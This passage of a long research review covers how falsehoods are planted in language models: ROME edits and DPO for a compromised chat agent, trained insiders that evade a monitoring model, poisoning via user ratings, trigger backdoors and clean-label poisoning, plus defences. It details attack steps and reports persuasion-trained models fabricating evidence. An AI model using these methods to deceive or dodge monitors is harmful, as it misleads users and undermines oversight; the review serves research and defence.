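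The preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones and contain more evidence. The researchers didn't test a version that rewarded long answers without evidence, so some of the benefit may come from the agent taking up more of the conversation.

### Changing one fact with ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) depends on a theory about where language models store facts. Each layer of a model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices and a simple function between them. According to the theory, the second matrix, W, works like a lookup table. When the model reads the name of the baseball player Kenny Lofton, the first part of the network produces a list of numbers characteristic of him, called the key k. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value v, which encodes what the model associates with Lofton, including baseball.

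An attacker who wants the model to recall that Lofton played football proceeds as follows.

1. They run the model on several texts that mention Lofton and average the keys it produces.
2. They search for a new value v* that makes the model complete "Kenny Lofton professionally plays the sport" with "football". A penalty discourages values that would change the model's other predictions.
3. They alter W so that Lofton's key now produces v*.

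The simplest alteration that achieves this is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. For any other key q, the output changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by kᵀq/kᵀk, which measures how much q overlaps with Lofton's key. The model's knowledge of another player stays the same if his key has no overlap, but if the overlap is 0.3, the output for his key shifts by 30% of (v* − Wk), and the model may start to associate him with football too. ROME's full formula adjusts the edit to reduce its effect on common keys, but some spillover remains.

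The edit changes one matrix in one layer, and Ju and colleagues chose the fifth layer in every model. For comparison, they tried to plant each falsehood by ordinary fine-tuning of that layer.

### How often the other agents adopted the falsehood

Each group had five agents with randomly assigned personalities, styles and hobbies. They talked for three rounds in a chatroom where everyone saw every message. The researchers tested three open models: Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They took 1,000 false claims from each of two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, whose questions come from Wikipedia. The table shows the adoption rate, the share of questions on which the benign agents gave the false answer after the discussion.

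| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | ROME only | DPO and ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CounterFact | 5.2% | 23.1% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 19.5% | 36.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 7B, CounterFact | 15.2% | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Vicuna 7B, zsRE | 9.1% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 11.0% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 7B, zsRE | 4.1% | 37.3% | 40.3% |

Agents that had not taken part in a discussion gave these false answers to at most 1.5% of CounterFact questions and about 5% of zsRE questions, so the compromised agent clearly had an effect. Adoption also rose gradually from round to round.

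The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative than it looks because fine-tuning mostly failed to plant the falsehood. After the chat, the fine-tuned Vicuna agent itself gave the false answer to only 12.2% of the CounterFact questions.

DPO made a large difference for Vicuna and a small one for Llama 3 and Gemma. The paper gives no error ranges for these rates, and with 1,000 questions, chance could produce Llama 3's gain of 2.4 points on CounterFact. Still, both models gained slightly on both datasets, so a small effect is plausible.

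On zsRE, DPO may have helped Vicuna mainly by keeping the compromised agent itself on the false answer. That agent gave the false answer after the chat 53.6% of the time, up from 38.1%, a slightly larger increase than among the benign agents. On CounterFact, the compromised agent's rate rose by only 8.3 points while the benign agents' rose by 19.1, which suggests that DPO also made it more persuasive.

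DPO had only a small effect on two of the three models, which is another reason to doubt the coding study's description of this attack as "persistent belief alignment".

### How firmly the compromised agent held its false belief

"Persistent" is also questionable. These are the rates at which the compromised agent itself gave the false answer on CounterFact, alone and after a chat with both stages of the attack in place:

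| Model | Alone | Alone, question reworded | After the chat | After the chat, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 98.6% | 52.4% | 62.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.6% | 62.7% | 79.5% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 93.4% | 58.7% | 61.7% | 53.4% |

The Vicuna and Gemma agents gave the false answer far less often after the chat. The other agents may have persuaded them to change it, or a long conversation may weaken the effect of an edit that ROME had optimised for a short prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Llama 3 was much more likely to keep giving the false answer, and it gave that answer to reworded questions more often after the chat than before, perhaps because its own earlier messages were still in its context.

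Rewording the question also made a big difference before the agents had interacted with anyone. If belief is defined strictly, as giving the same answer to every wording, the edited Vicuna agent believed only about half of the falsehoods the attacker had planted.

The benign agents also often didn't know the true answer to begin with. Without any discussion, the models gave the listed true answer to between 33% and 51% of the CounterFact questions and between 13% and 24% of the zsRE ones, so in many cases the attack probably supplied a missing answer rather than replacing a true belief. Some of the listed true answers are also doubtful. One gives Canada as the country where *Doctor Who*, a BBC programme, was developed, so a model that correctly answered "the United Kingdom" would have scored zero for both the true and the false answer.

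### The effect of a bare assertion

The researchers also tested single agents without editing their weights. They put the false answer into the prompt, either alone or with evidence invented by the same model or by GPT-4. Each cell gives the rate of false answers on CounterFact, then the rate of true ones.

| Model | No claim | Bare claim | Claim with the model's own evidence | Claim with GPT-4's evidence |
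|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.5%, 50.5% | 47.7%, 37.8% | 87.1%, 11.1% | 95.3%, 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4%, 46.6% | 75.7%, 37.8% | 90.6%, 13.3% | 96.1%, 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0%, 32.9% | 96.0%, 17.1% | 96.7%, 11.0% | 99.9%, 12.3% |

A bare claim raised Llama 3's rate of false answers from 1.4% to 75.7%, and Gemma's to 96.0%, so misleading these models doesn't require a skilled persuader. Vicuna resisted bare claims better, which left more room for evidence to increase its false answers, and DPO also strengthened the attack most on Vicuna. Resistance to bare claims can't fully explain DPO's effect, because evidence increased Llama 3's false answers by 15 points here, yet DPO added little to the attack on a group of Llama 3 agents. An unedited Llama 3 may already write such detailed messages that training it to write longer ones changes little.

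For Llama 3, evidence had a larger effect on the true answers. A bare claim reduced them by only 9 points, and adding the model's own evidence reduced them by another 24 points.

Groups adopted falsehoods much less often than single agents with the same kind of evidence in their prompts (38.4% versus 90.6% for Llama 3). In a group, other agents may state the true answer, and the compromised agent sometimes doesn't state the false one.

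### Toxic claims, group size and speaking order

Ju and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write offensive replacements for the true answers, such as the claim that Kenny Lofton was a beggar. With both stages of the attack, the benign agents adopted these replacements in 15% to 18% of cases on CounterFact and 10% to 11% on zsRE. On the offensive version of zsRE, DPO slightly reduced adoption for Vicuna and Gemma.

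The paper attributes the lower rates to the models' safety training. That may be right, but most of the resistance seems to come from the compromised agent. After the chat, it gave the offensive CounterFact answer only 25% of the time for Vicuna and Gemma and 37% for Llama 3. The benign agents gave that answer 62% as often as the compromised agent for Vicuna, 41% as often for Llama 3 and 73% as often for Gemma. These ratios are only moderately below those for ordinary falsehoods (67%, 48% and 82%).

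Many of the offensive answers also make no sense. One places the mountain Aconcagua in "dumpster diving", which a model could reject as gibberish without any safety training. Another answer replaces English with Tagalog as a language declared by law in the Philippines. This isn't offensive, and it is barely false because the country's other official language is based on Tagalog.

The researchers tested the effect of group size using Vicuna and CounterFact. The adoption rate was 45.8% with two agents, 41.2% with three, 42.3% with five and 28.8% with ten. They conclude that small communities are more vulnerable, which is true of the share of agents deceived. However, the average number deceived rose with group size, from 0.5 to 0.8, 1.7 and 2.6.

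Speaking order had a larger effect than DPO for two of the three models:

| When the compromised agent speaks | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| In random order | 48.7% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| Last | 31.2% | 49.5% | 21.9% |

Ju and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable speaking order keeps the benign agents from becoming consistently suspicious of the attacker, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that speaking in the middle works best, since a random order includes those positions. Ju and colleagues also write that speaking first biases the discussion more than speaking last, but the Llama 3 results show the opposite.

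### What remains in stored chats

After the discussion, a benign agent could leave the chatroom and return to its usual answers. The researchers therefore tested agents that save their chats and look them up later through RAG. The software split each chat into 15 passages, one for each agent in each round, and stored them with the chats about all the other claims. Only one stored chat dealt with each question. A benign agent then answered the question without the original conversation, using one to ten retrieved passages.

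| Model, CounterFact | False answers after the live chat | One passage | Ten passages | True answers with ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 27.0% | 40.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.4% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 38.5% | 50.7% | 14.9% |

With ten passages, the false answers were about as common as right after the chat. On zsRE, the rates were 31.5% for Vicuna, 26.0% for Llama 3 and 27.7% for Gemma. Offensive claims persisted less often, at rates of 4% to 21%.

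Deleting the whole chat should end the effect, because the benign agents' weights never change, but removing only the compromised agent's three messages might not, because the benign agents may have repeated the claim in their own messages. The test doesn't cover whether the effect weakens over time or when the store also contains reliable documents on the same subject. It could in either case, because the retrieval program might then find a better source.

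### Side effects and detection

A platform might test each agent before admitting it. Ju and colleagues used MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, to check whether such a test would reveal the attack. Average scores barely changed after both stages with CounterFact edits. They rose from 48.50 to 48.51 for Vicuna and from 13.71 to 13.72 for Gemma, and stayed at 66.59 for Llama 3.

Gemma's result means little. Its score is below the roughly 25 expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring probably failed to recognise many of its answers. The other two results are credible but unsurprising, because an exam covering 57 subjects is unlikely to include questions about Kenny Lofton's career.

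Questions close to the edited fact reveal more than general tests do. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to plant misinformation in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and succeeded for 87% to 99% of single facts. The edits changed Llama 3's scores on general tests by at most 1.3 points. But on a set of questions whose answers should have stayed the same, the three models kept only 41% to 50% of their answers. A platform that suspected an edit could look for this damage to the model's recall of other facts, if it could guess which subject the attacker had chosen.

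The planted facts also did little to change conclusions that depend on them. Mao and colleagues asked questions that require several steps of reasoning. An example would be asking where the sport that Lofton played was invented. The models gave the answer implied by the false facts on 16% to 22% of these questions before the edits and on 18% to 24% afterwards, even though the edited models almost always stated the planted facts themselves.

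ROME worked better for real changes, such as a country getting a new leader, than for invented ones. Five models scored 42% to 55% on questions about real changes and 17% to 24% on questions about invented changes. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that plausible falsehoods are easier to plant. But the two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, since about 76% of those on real changes need only two steps, compared with 38% of those on invented changes.

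Mao and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise edited facts from a model's outputs and internal activity. It detected ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, with high accuracy. Such classifiers work poorly on edits made with methods they weren't trained on. Undoing a ROME edit is difficult without the original weights, which in this scenario only the attacker may have.

### Evidence from newer models

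The adoption rates measured in 2024 are for small models that developers have since replaced. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole two-stage attack on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies test parts of it, usually by telling the persuader what to argue for instead of editing its weights.

Stronger models can almost certainly adopt falsehoods from others too. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o on exam-style questions. Three misleading messages in a row reduced its accuracy from 55.85% to 27.32%, so it kept about half of its correct answers. The paper describes 27.32% as the share of correct answers that GPT-4o kept, but the figure is a share of all the questions. Messages arguing for the truth raised its accuracy to 93.52%, which suggests that it was easy to persuade in either direction.

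In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), one malicious agent joined a group of GPT-4.1 agents discussing a news article. The attacker had misinformation written by GPT-5, while each of the other agents had part of the truth. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the normal agents included it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 identified all of these falsehoods when it had the complete article, so the groups failed to combine knowledge that would have exposed them. After three rounds of discussion, the agents retained 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% without the attacker.

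A mistaken agent can have such an effect without being malicious. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports debates between three GLM-4.7-Flash agents on questions of moral judgement. Giving one agent a false fact lowered accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, and giving it to all three lowered accuracy by 32.5 points. Giving one agent a true passage made no clear difference, so the harm didn't come merely from adding text.

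### Better preference pairs

Training for persuasiveness has also improved, mostly because researchers changed how they choose the preferred answer. In 2024 they preferred long arguments full of evidence, whether or not these would convince anyone. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also led by Tianjie Ju, instead counted an argument as preferred if it had changed a listener's answer. The persuader could use eleven strategies, including repetition, flattery and appeals to authority. For each false claim, the researchers paired messages that had worked with messages that had failed, and trained on these pairs with DPO.

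No strategy works for every claim. Appeals to authority persuaded GPT-4o that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich, but a large number of superficial arguments worked better for the claim that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai. After training, three small open models persuaded listeners more often with most of the strategies, and used more varied strategies when free to choose. Before training, even the best persuader had struggled to exceed a 50% success rate, and GPT-4o had resisted far better than the small models. Success fell when the researchers reworded the question.

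*Persuasion from Within* (Bangyan Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this DPO method on newer models. Three benign agents running on Qwen3.5 9B and one insider running on Qwen3 4B debated 400 difficult exam questions for three rounds. The insider had to argue for a particular wrong option. A separate language model read each debate and tried to identify the insider.

| Insider | Accuracy of the benign agents | Debates in which the monitor identified the insider |
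|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | not applicable |
| Trained with the 2025 DPO method | 53.5% | 40.2% |
| P-RL, an earlier persuader trained by reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| The paper's own attack | 25.4% | 13.0% |

An untrained Qwen3 4B insider already reduced accuracy to 61.0%, so about half of the accuracy loss caused by the DPO insider required no preference training, much as in the 2024 study.

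The paper's own attack achieves more with DPO. The insider trains in four steps, then plans its messages during the debate.

1. From records of past debates, the attacker trains a small model to imitate the benign agents.
2. The insider writes several messages for the same situation. The imitation predicts how far each would move the group towards the wrong answer, and DPO trains the insider to prefer the more effective ones. Accuracy falls from 61.0% to 57.1%.
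3. The insider practises whole debates against the imitation, using reinforcement learning. Accuracy falls to 45.4%.
4. The attacker repeats the DPO step with situations from debates against the real agents. Accuracy falls to 31.9%.

In the actual debate, the insider again writes several messages and sends the one that the imitation predicts will work best, which lowers accuracy to 25.4%. DPO contributes much more in step 4 than in step 2, probably because by then the insider writes better messages to choose from.

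The trained insider learned to present derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong option, to assert that option confidently, and to claim that the group had already agreed on it. These habits were hard to distinguish from ordinary debate. The monitor accused some agent in 20.5% of debates even when there was no insider. The attack also worked on four other sets of questions that weren't used in training. It requires access to the group beforehand, including about 3,000 recorded debates and another 3,000 live ones.

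Training for persuasion can produce dishonesty even when nobody asks for it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to reward models only for changing a listener's beliefs. After training, the models fabricated evidence more than four times as often per game. A developer who wanted a good negotiator could therefore end up with something close to the attacker's persuasive agent, lacking only the planted falsehood.

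### Teaching the other agents to resist

In another version of the 2024 paper, Ju and colleagues tested two simple defences. They changed the platform's prompts to make agents verify claims critically, and they added supervisory agents to watch the conversation. They report that both substantially reduced the spread. The prompts add almost no overhead, but an agent that checks a claim only against its own memory has little basis for judging it when it never knew the answer, as was often the case on these datasets.

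DPO can also make the benign agents harder to persuade. Ju, Sun and colleagues ran their insider against the benign agents and sampled several replies to each attack. They then trained the agents to prefer replies that kept the answer the agent had given in a debate without an insider over replies that abandoned it. This training raised the agents' accuracy under attack from 25.4% to 68.8%. Accuracy was 68.1% against P-RL, which was not used in the training. Three defences that filter messages gave accuracies of only 32% to 46% against the paper's own attack.

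The preference label again doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so training rewards an agent for keeping a wrong answer as well as a right one. This could have made the agents more likely to reject valid corrections. But their accuracy in debates without an insider rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, so the training doesn't seem to have caused much of this problem. The researchers did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents, however, and an attacker with access to those agents could repeat all four steps.

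## False facts taught through user ratings

Many chatbots let users give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some providers later train their models on these ratings. An ordinary user could therefore influence a model without the control over its weights that an attacker needs to train an insider. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could teach a model a false fact this way. The attack often worked when the model had to choose between given statements, but mostly failed when the model answered in its own words.

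### What a rating can change

The attacker in this study can write prompts and rate the replies, but can't edit a reply, see the model's weights or remove anyone else's ratings. Hillel and colleagues list three reasons this kind of feedback has seemed low-risk: honest ratings should outweigh one malicious user's, preference training supposedly affects tone and style more than knowledge, and users can't put their own text into the training data as a reply.

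The last reason is weak, because a user can ask a model to say almost anything and then approve of the result.

Most of the experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method that suits thumbs-up buttons because it needs only single answers marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs. Let r be the same log-ratio as in DPO, which is positive if training has made the answer likelier. Let f be 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The loss for one rated answer is

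loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r − z])

where z measures how far the model's replies to the prompt have drifted from the reference model's overall. Before training, r and z are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. With β = 0.1, as in the study, and z = 0, the loss for an approved answer falls to 0.27 once r reaches 10. A rejected answer gets the same loss at r = −10. If z is 2, the approved answer's loss at r = 10 is 0.31, because some of its gain only matches the general drift.

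KTO's update for an answer is largest when r is close to z and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. KTO therefore changes the model little in response to ratings that strongly conflict with the model's current preferences, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks opposite to the user ratings. Neither method takes into account whether an answer is true.

### Why the attacker rewards an uncertain answer

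Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt, and gives the false one with probability p. A thumbs-up for the false answer raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.99, the rating changes almost nothing, because the answer has almost no probability left to gain. If p is 0.01, a rating has a large effect, but the attacker sees the false answer only about once in a hundred attempts.

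The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. An answer that the model gives half of the time is thus about 25 times as useful as one it gives 1% or 99% of the time. Also giving a thumbs-down to the true answer whenever it appears doubles the effect at every p, so the best value is still 0.5.

The value of r starts at exactly zero for every prompt, so the attack can't work by choosing prompts where r starts near zero, as Hillel and colleagues also argue it does. An uncertain answer must help because its probability has room to move.

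The attacker thus needs a prompt that makes the model choose roughly at random between a true statement and a false one. Such prompts made GPT-5 give the false statement 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5 7B and 68% for Zephyr 7B. The researchers didn't train GPT-5 on any ratings, so its result shows only that a strong model will produce the replies the attacker needs.

The attack matters only if the false answer also appears when another user asks a plain question. This can happen because the model uses many of the same weights for the attacker's prompt and the other user's. If the attacker includes the plain question in their prompt, training makes the false answer more likely in text containing the question, and some of this effect may remain without the rest of the prompt. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and including the question did make the attack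 stronger.

### Direct access compared with ratings

Hillel and colleagues first tested how well preference training could teach a model false facts under ideal conditions for the attacker. They poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training items by putting false answers to plain questions directly into the data and marking them as good. After training, Zephyr 7B gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU exam, barely changed, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%.

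The researchers then allowed the attacker only prompts and ratings. They tried to plant claims about invented animals called "wag" and "drizzle", false financial news such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check. They again poisoned 200 of 2,000 items, except in the tests with open questions about animals and news, where they tried several sizes and poisoned shares.

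| Target and access | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, direct access | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals, ratings only | 5% | 51% | no effect |
| Invented animals, ratings only, plain question included | 5% | 65% | no effect |
| Financial news, ratings only | 34% | 80.7% | no effect |
| Insecure code, ratings only | not stated | 53% | 60% |

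The multiple-choice questions about animals had two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half of the time. The score of 51% means the attack removed the model's preference for the true statement without creating one for the false statement. Even 65% is a mild preference. The result for financial news is stronger, although the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, probably because small models often guess about finance.

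The open questions better reflect what a user would see. For both animals and news, the attack had no effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. The attacker needed 25 times as many poisoned items as in the test with direct access, for about a sixth of the effect. Hillel and colleagues expect that more ratings would close the gap, but they base this on only one positive result. They also trained the model more gently for the open questions, with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, so the form of the question may not explain the whole difference.

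The code attack worked on open questions with just 200 poisoned items, though it made the model write insecure code, which isn't a false belief. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' view of preference training as a choice among things a model already knows.

Other research also gives reason for caution about forced-choice results. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on documents with false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When the choice was between the true and false capitals, the models gave the false one a higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In another test, a fixed rule used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The rule picked the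 false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. These models learned from documents, so the gap between the two tests may differ for models trained on ratings.

Hillel and colleagues also ran the rating attack with DPO, using the same data as for KTO. They report false answers in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice rate is much lower than KTO's 51% to 65%. They also do not make clear whether 11% is the final rate or an increase over the original model's rate. If it is the final rate, it is only slightly above the original model's 5%. The comparison suggests that DPO is somewhat vulnerable, but it does not suggest that the choice between DPO and KTO is unimportant.

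### Attacks by people who supply the data

Someone who contributes whole preference pairs has more control than a user who can only rate answers. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds poisoned pairs to the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Hillel and colleagues, such studies typically assume an attacker who controls both the question and the answer.

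Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, considered dishonest annotators who swap the preferred and rejected answers. They used 42,537 answer pairs meant to make models less harmful. In one version, called a backdoor attack, they also added a trigger to the poisoned prompts so that the model would learn to be harmful only when the trigger was present.

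Swapping a carefully chosen 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was about as effective as swapping a random 4%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's replies to prompts with the trigger at 3.42 out of 5 after the chosen swaps and 3.43 after the random ones. The chosen pairs were those in which a cleanly trained model most confidently distinguished the preferred reply from the rejected one. Swapping their labels probably has more effect because it contradicts the rest of the data most sharply, so DPO adjusts the model more in response. To find these pairs, the attacker has to train a clean copy of the model first, and the most effective pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma.

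Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Swapping a chosen 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as swapping a random 50%.

An inspector could in principle notice swapped labels, but *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on image-reading models that uses only correct labels. For example, to make a model describe junk food as healthy, the attacker contributes photos of healthy food, each with a preferred answer that calls it healthy and a rejected one that calls it unhealthy. The attacker first changes the pixels slightly, so that training on these photos moves the model's weights in roughly the same direction as training it to call junk food healthy. To find these changes, the attacker calculates both directions using the model's weights and adjusts the photos until the directions are close.

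With poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the clean data, the attack made Qwen3-VL-2B call junk food healthy in 97.0% of test photos, Qwen3-VL-8B in 87.0% and InternVL3.5-8B in 48.5%. Raising the share to 5% increased these rates to 97.5%, 98.0% and 73.5%. All three models still described healthy food correctly at least 95.5% of the time.

The attack's success rate varied for other false descriptions. When 2% of the training pairs were poisoned, Qwen3-VL-2B described red traffic lights as green 98.0% of the time and identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden 79.8% of the time. At 5%, it described red cars as blue 66.5% of the time. Swapping the labels on unaltered photos produced similar rates of 98.5%, 83.8% and 64.0%, so altering the pixels makes the attack harder to notice but not much stronger. Photos prepared for Qwen3-VL-2B worked less well on three other models, succeeding 12.5% to 59.0% of the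 time.

Poisoned preferences don't always have such large effects. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attempt to make models express a negative view of AI in response to any prompt about it. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The paper suggests that the models' learned preference for the poisoned answers only partly affected what they wrote. Similarly, the rating attack changed choices between given statements more easily than open answers.

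### Whether the number or the share matters

A large provider may collect millions of ratings. In a set of two million, 200 poisoned ratings would make up 0.01%, compared with 10% in the experiment. To match the experiment, the attacker would need 200,000 poisoned ratings if success depends on their share of the set, but only 200 if it depends on their number.

The main evidence that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo,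 which they trained through OpenAI's public service. In pre-training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

These experiments used triggers and example answers, but Hillel and colleagues found a similar pattern with ratings. With 100 poisoned items about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

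*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises results from PoisonBench, a set of tests for poisoned preference data, in which the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning and preference data, including PoisonBench, did not examine how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. In a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples and their share rise together, so such results can't show which one matters.

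Much of the disagreement may depend on whether the clean data contradicts the poisoned data. A trigger appears only in poisoned examples, so extra clean data does little to make the model unlearn it. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model more harmful without a trigger, the clean pairs directly opposed the poisoned ones, and they had to poison a large share of the data. Similarly, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general loss of quality grows as a power of the poisoned share.

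The number of honest ratings that contradict a false fact depends on its subject. Few honest users ask about wags, so few ratings would contradict a claim about them. Many people ask about the S&P 500, and their ratings of true answers would compete with the attacker's. The ordinary ratings in the experiment came from a general-purpose dataset, so the 73% figure may be too high for a subject that real users often ask about. A number of poisoned examples small enough to be practical for a backdoor may also not be enough for a fact without a trigger. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a false fact of that kind.

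Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written by an ordinary copy for other users, the trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Increasing the poisoned lists to 100,000 without adding clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers.

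This result depends on more than the number or share of poisoned examples. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell from that data which of them goes with German. The clean lists show that the task also occurs without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 poisoned examples made Gemma 3 4B answer like someone from the 19th century in 77.3% of replies to Michael, while 100 in a dataset of the same size did so in only 7.7%.

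In the rating attack, the attacker's unusual prompt could act like the name Michael. If the ordinary ratings include true answers to plain questions about wags, the model may learn to give the false answer only after the unusual prompt. Other users would then rarely see the falsehood. Clarke and colleagues didn't train on user ratings, so this is only a prediction.

### How realistic the attack is

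Hillel and colleagues assume that providers periodically update their models with user feedback. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update wasn't an attack, but it shows that feedback can influence a public model in ways its developer didn't intend.

The experiment left out many things that could weaken the attack in practice. The researchers built the rating data themselves and trained open models with 7 billion parameters, and every poisoned rating went into the training set. A provider might use only a sample of the ratings, combine them with other signals or remove suspicious ones. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test, and they contacted major providers about the problem. An attacker also couldn't tell whether the ratings had worked until a new version of the model came out.

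Effort is less of an obstacle. One patient person could give 100 ratings by hand, although the 5,000 used in the successful test with open questions would probably require automation or many accounts. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) had already warned that malicious chatbot users could repeatedly ask for new replies and rate each one. The attack is most plausible for subjects that few others ask about, such as a small company or an invented product.

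Real users sometimes reward bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a conversation from existing logs in which a user responded positively after bypassing a model's safety rules. The user may have been pleased that the trick worked. A provider that treated such feedback as a sign of quality would train its model to give harmful answers, whatever the user intended. The example involves harmful content rather than a planted falsehood, so it shows that misleading feedback exists but not that anyone has used it to change a public model's answers about a fact.

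### Defences for training on ratings

Hillel and colleagues call for better defences but don't test any. In their attack, the false statement or insecure setting is already in the prompt, so a provider could exclude ratings of replies that mostly repeat the user's own text. This would also remove some honest ratings, such as those of proofreading, and would miss false answers that a model sometimes gives even when the prompt doesn't contain them.

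If the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, collecting more honest feedback is a poor defence. Limiting how many ratings one account can give on the same subject would help more, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. The provider could also check approved replies for accuracy before training on them. This is easier for well-known facts than for obscure ones, which other users are also least likely to correct.

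*CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model, which predicts ratings, on a large amount of noisy feedback and a small amount known to be reliable. In examples from the paper, chatbots trained with this reward model refused harmful requests that those trained with ordinary reward models answered. But the method is designed to handle noise, whereas an attacker's ratings all favour the same falsehood, and a small reliable set may not contain anything about it.

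Replacing users with a language model as the judge would remove the attacker's access. However, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things that a model misses. A judge model could also share the trained model's mistakes.

Jian and Yang tested three filters for unusual training examples. The best one caught 12.9% of the poisoned photos when it flagged 10% of all photos, hardly better than chance. Compressing the photos before training considerably weakened the attack on car colours, but the other attacks still worked if the attacker supplied more poisoned pairs.

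The results of Clarke and colleagues suggest that it would also be safer for a provider to test a model trained on the full data mixture. A test model trained only on a suspicious batch may show no effect, even if the same batch would create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. For planted facts, the tests should include open questions as well as multiple choice, and both plain prompts and prompts like those in the suspicious ratings.

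## How deeply an implanted falsehood is held and how long it lasts

A model may state a falsehood because the model believes it, because the prompt asks for it, or because training changed the model's answer to one type of question. These cases can look the same in a single reply, but an agent that merely repeats a claim will probably drop it once someone objects. Slocum and colleagues designed tests to distinguish these cases. They wanted to help developers control what a model believes, though an attacker could use the same methods.

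They implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time, and compared three methods:

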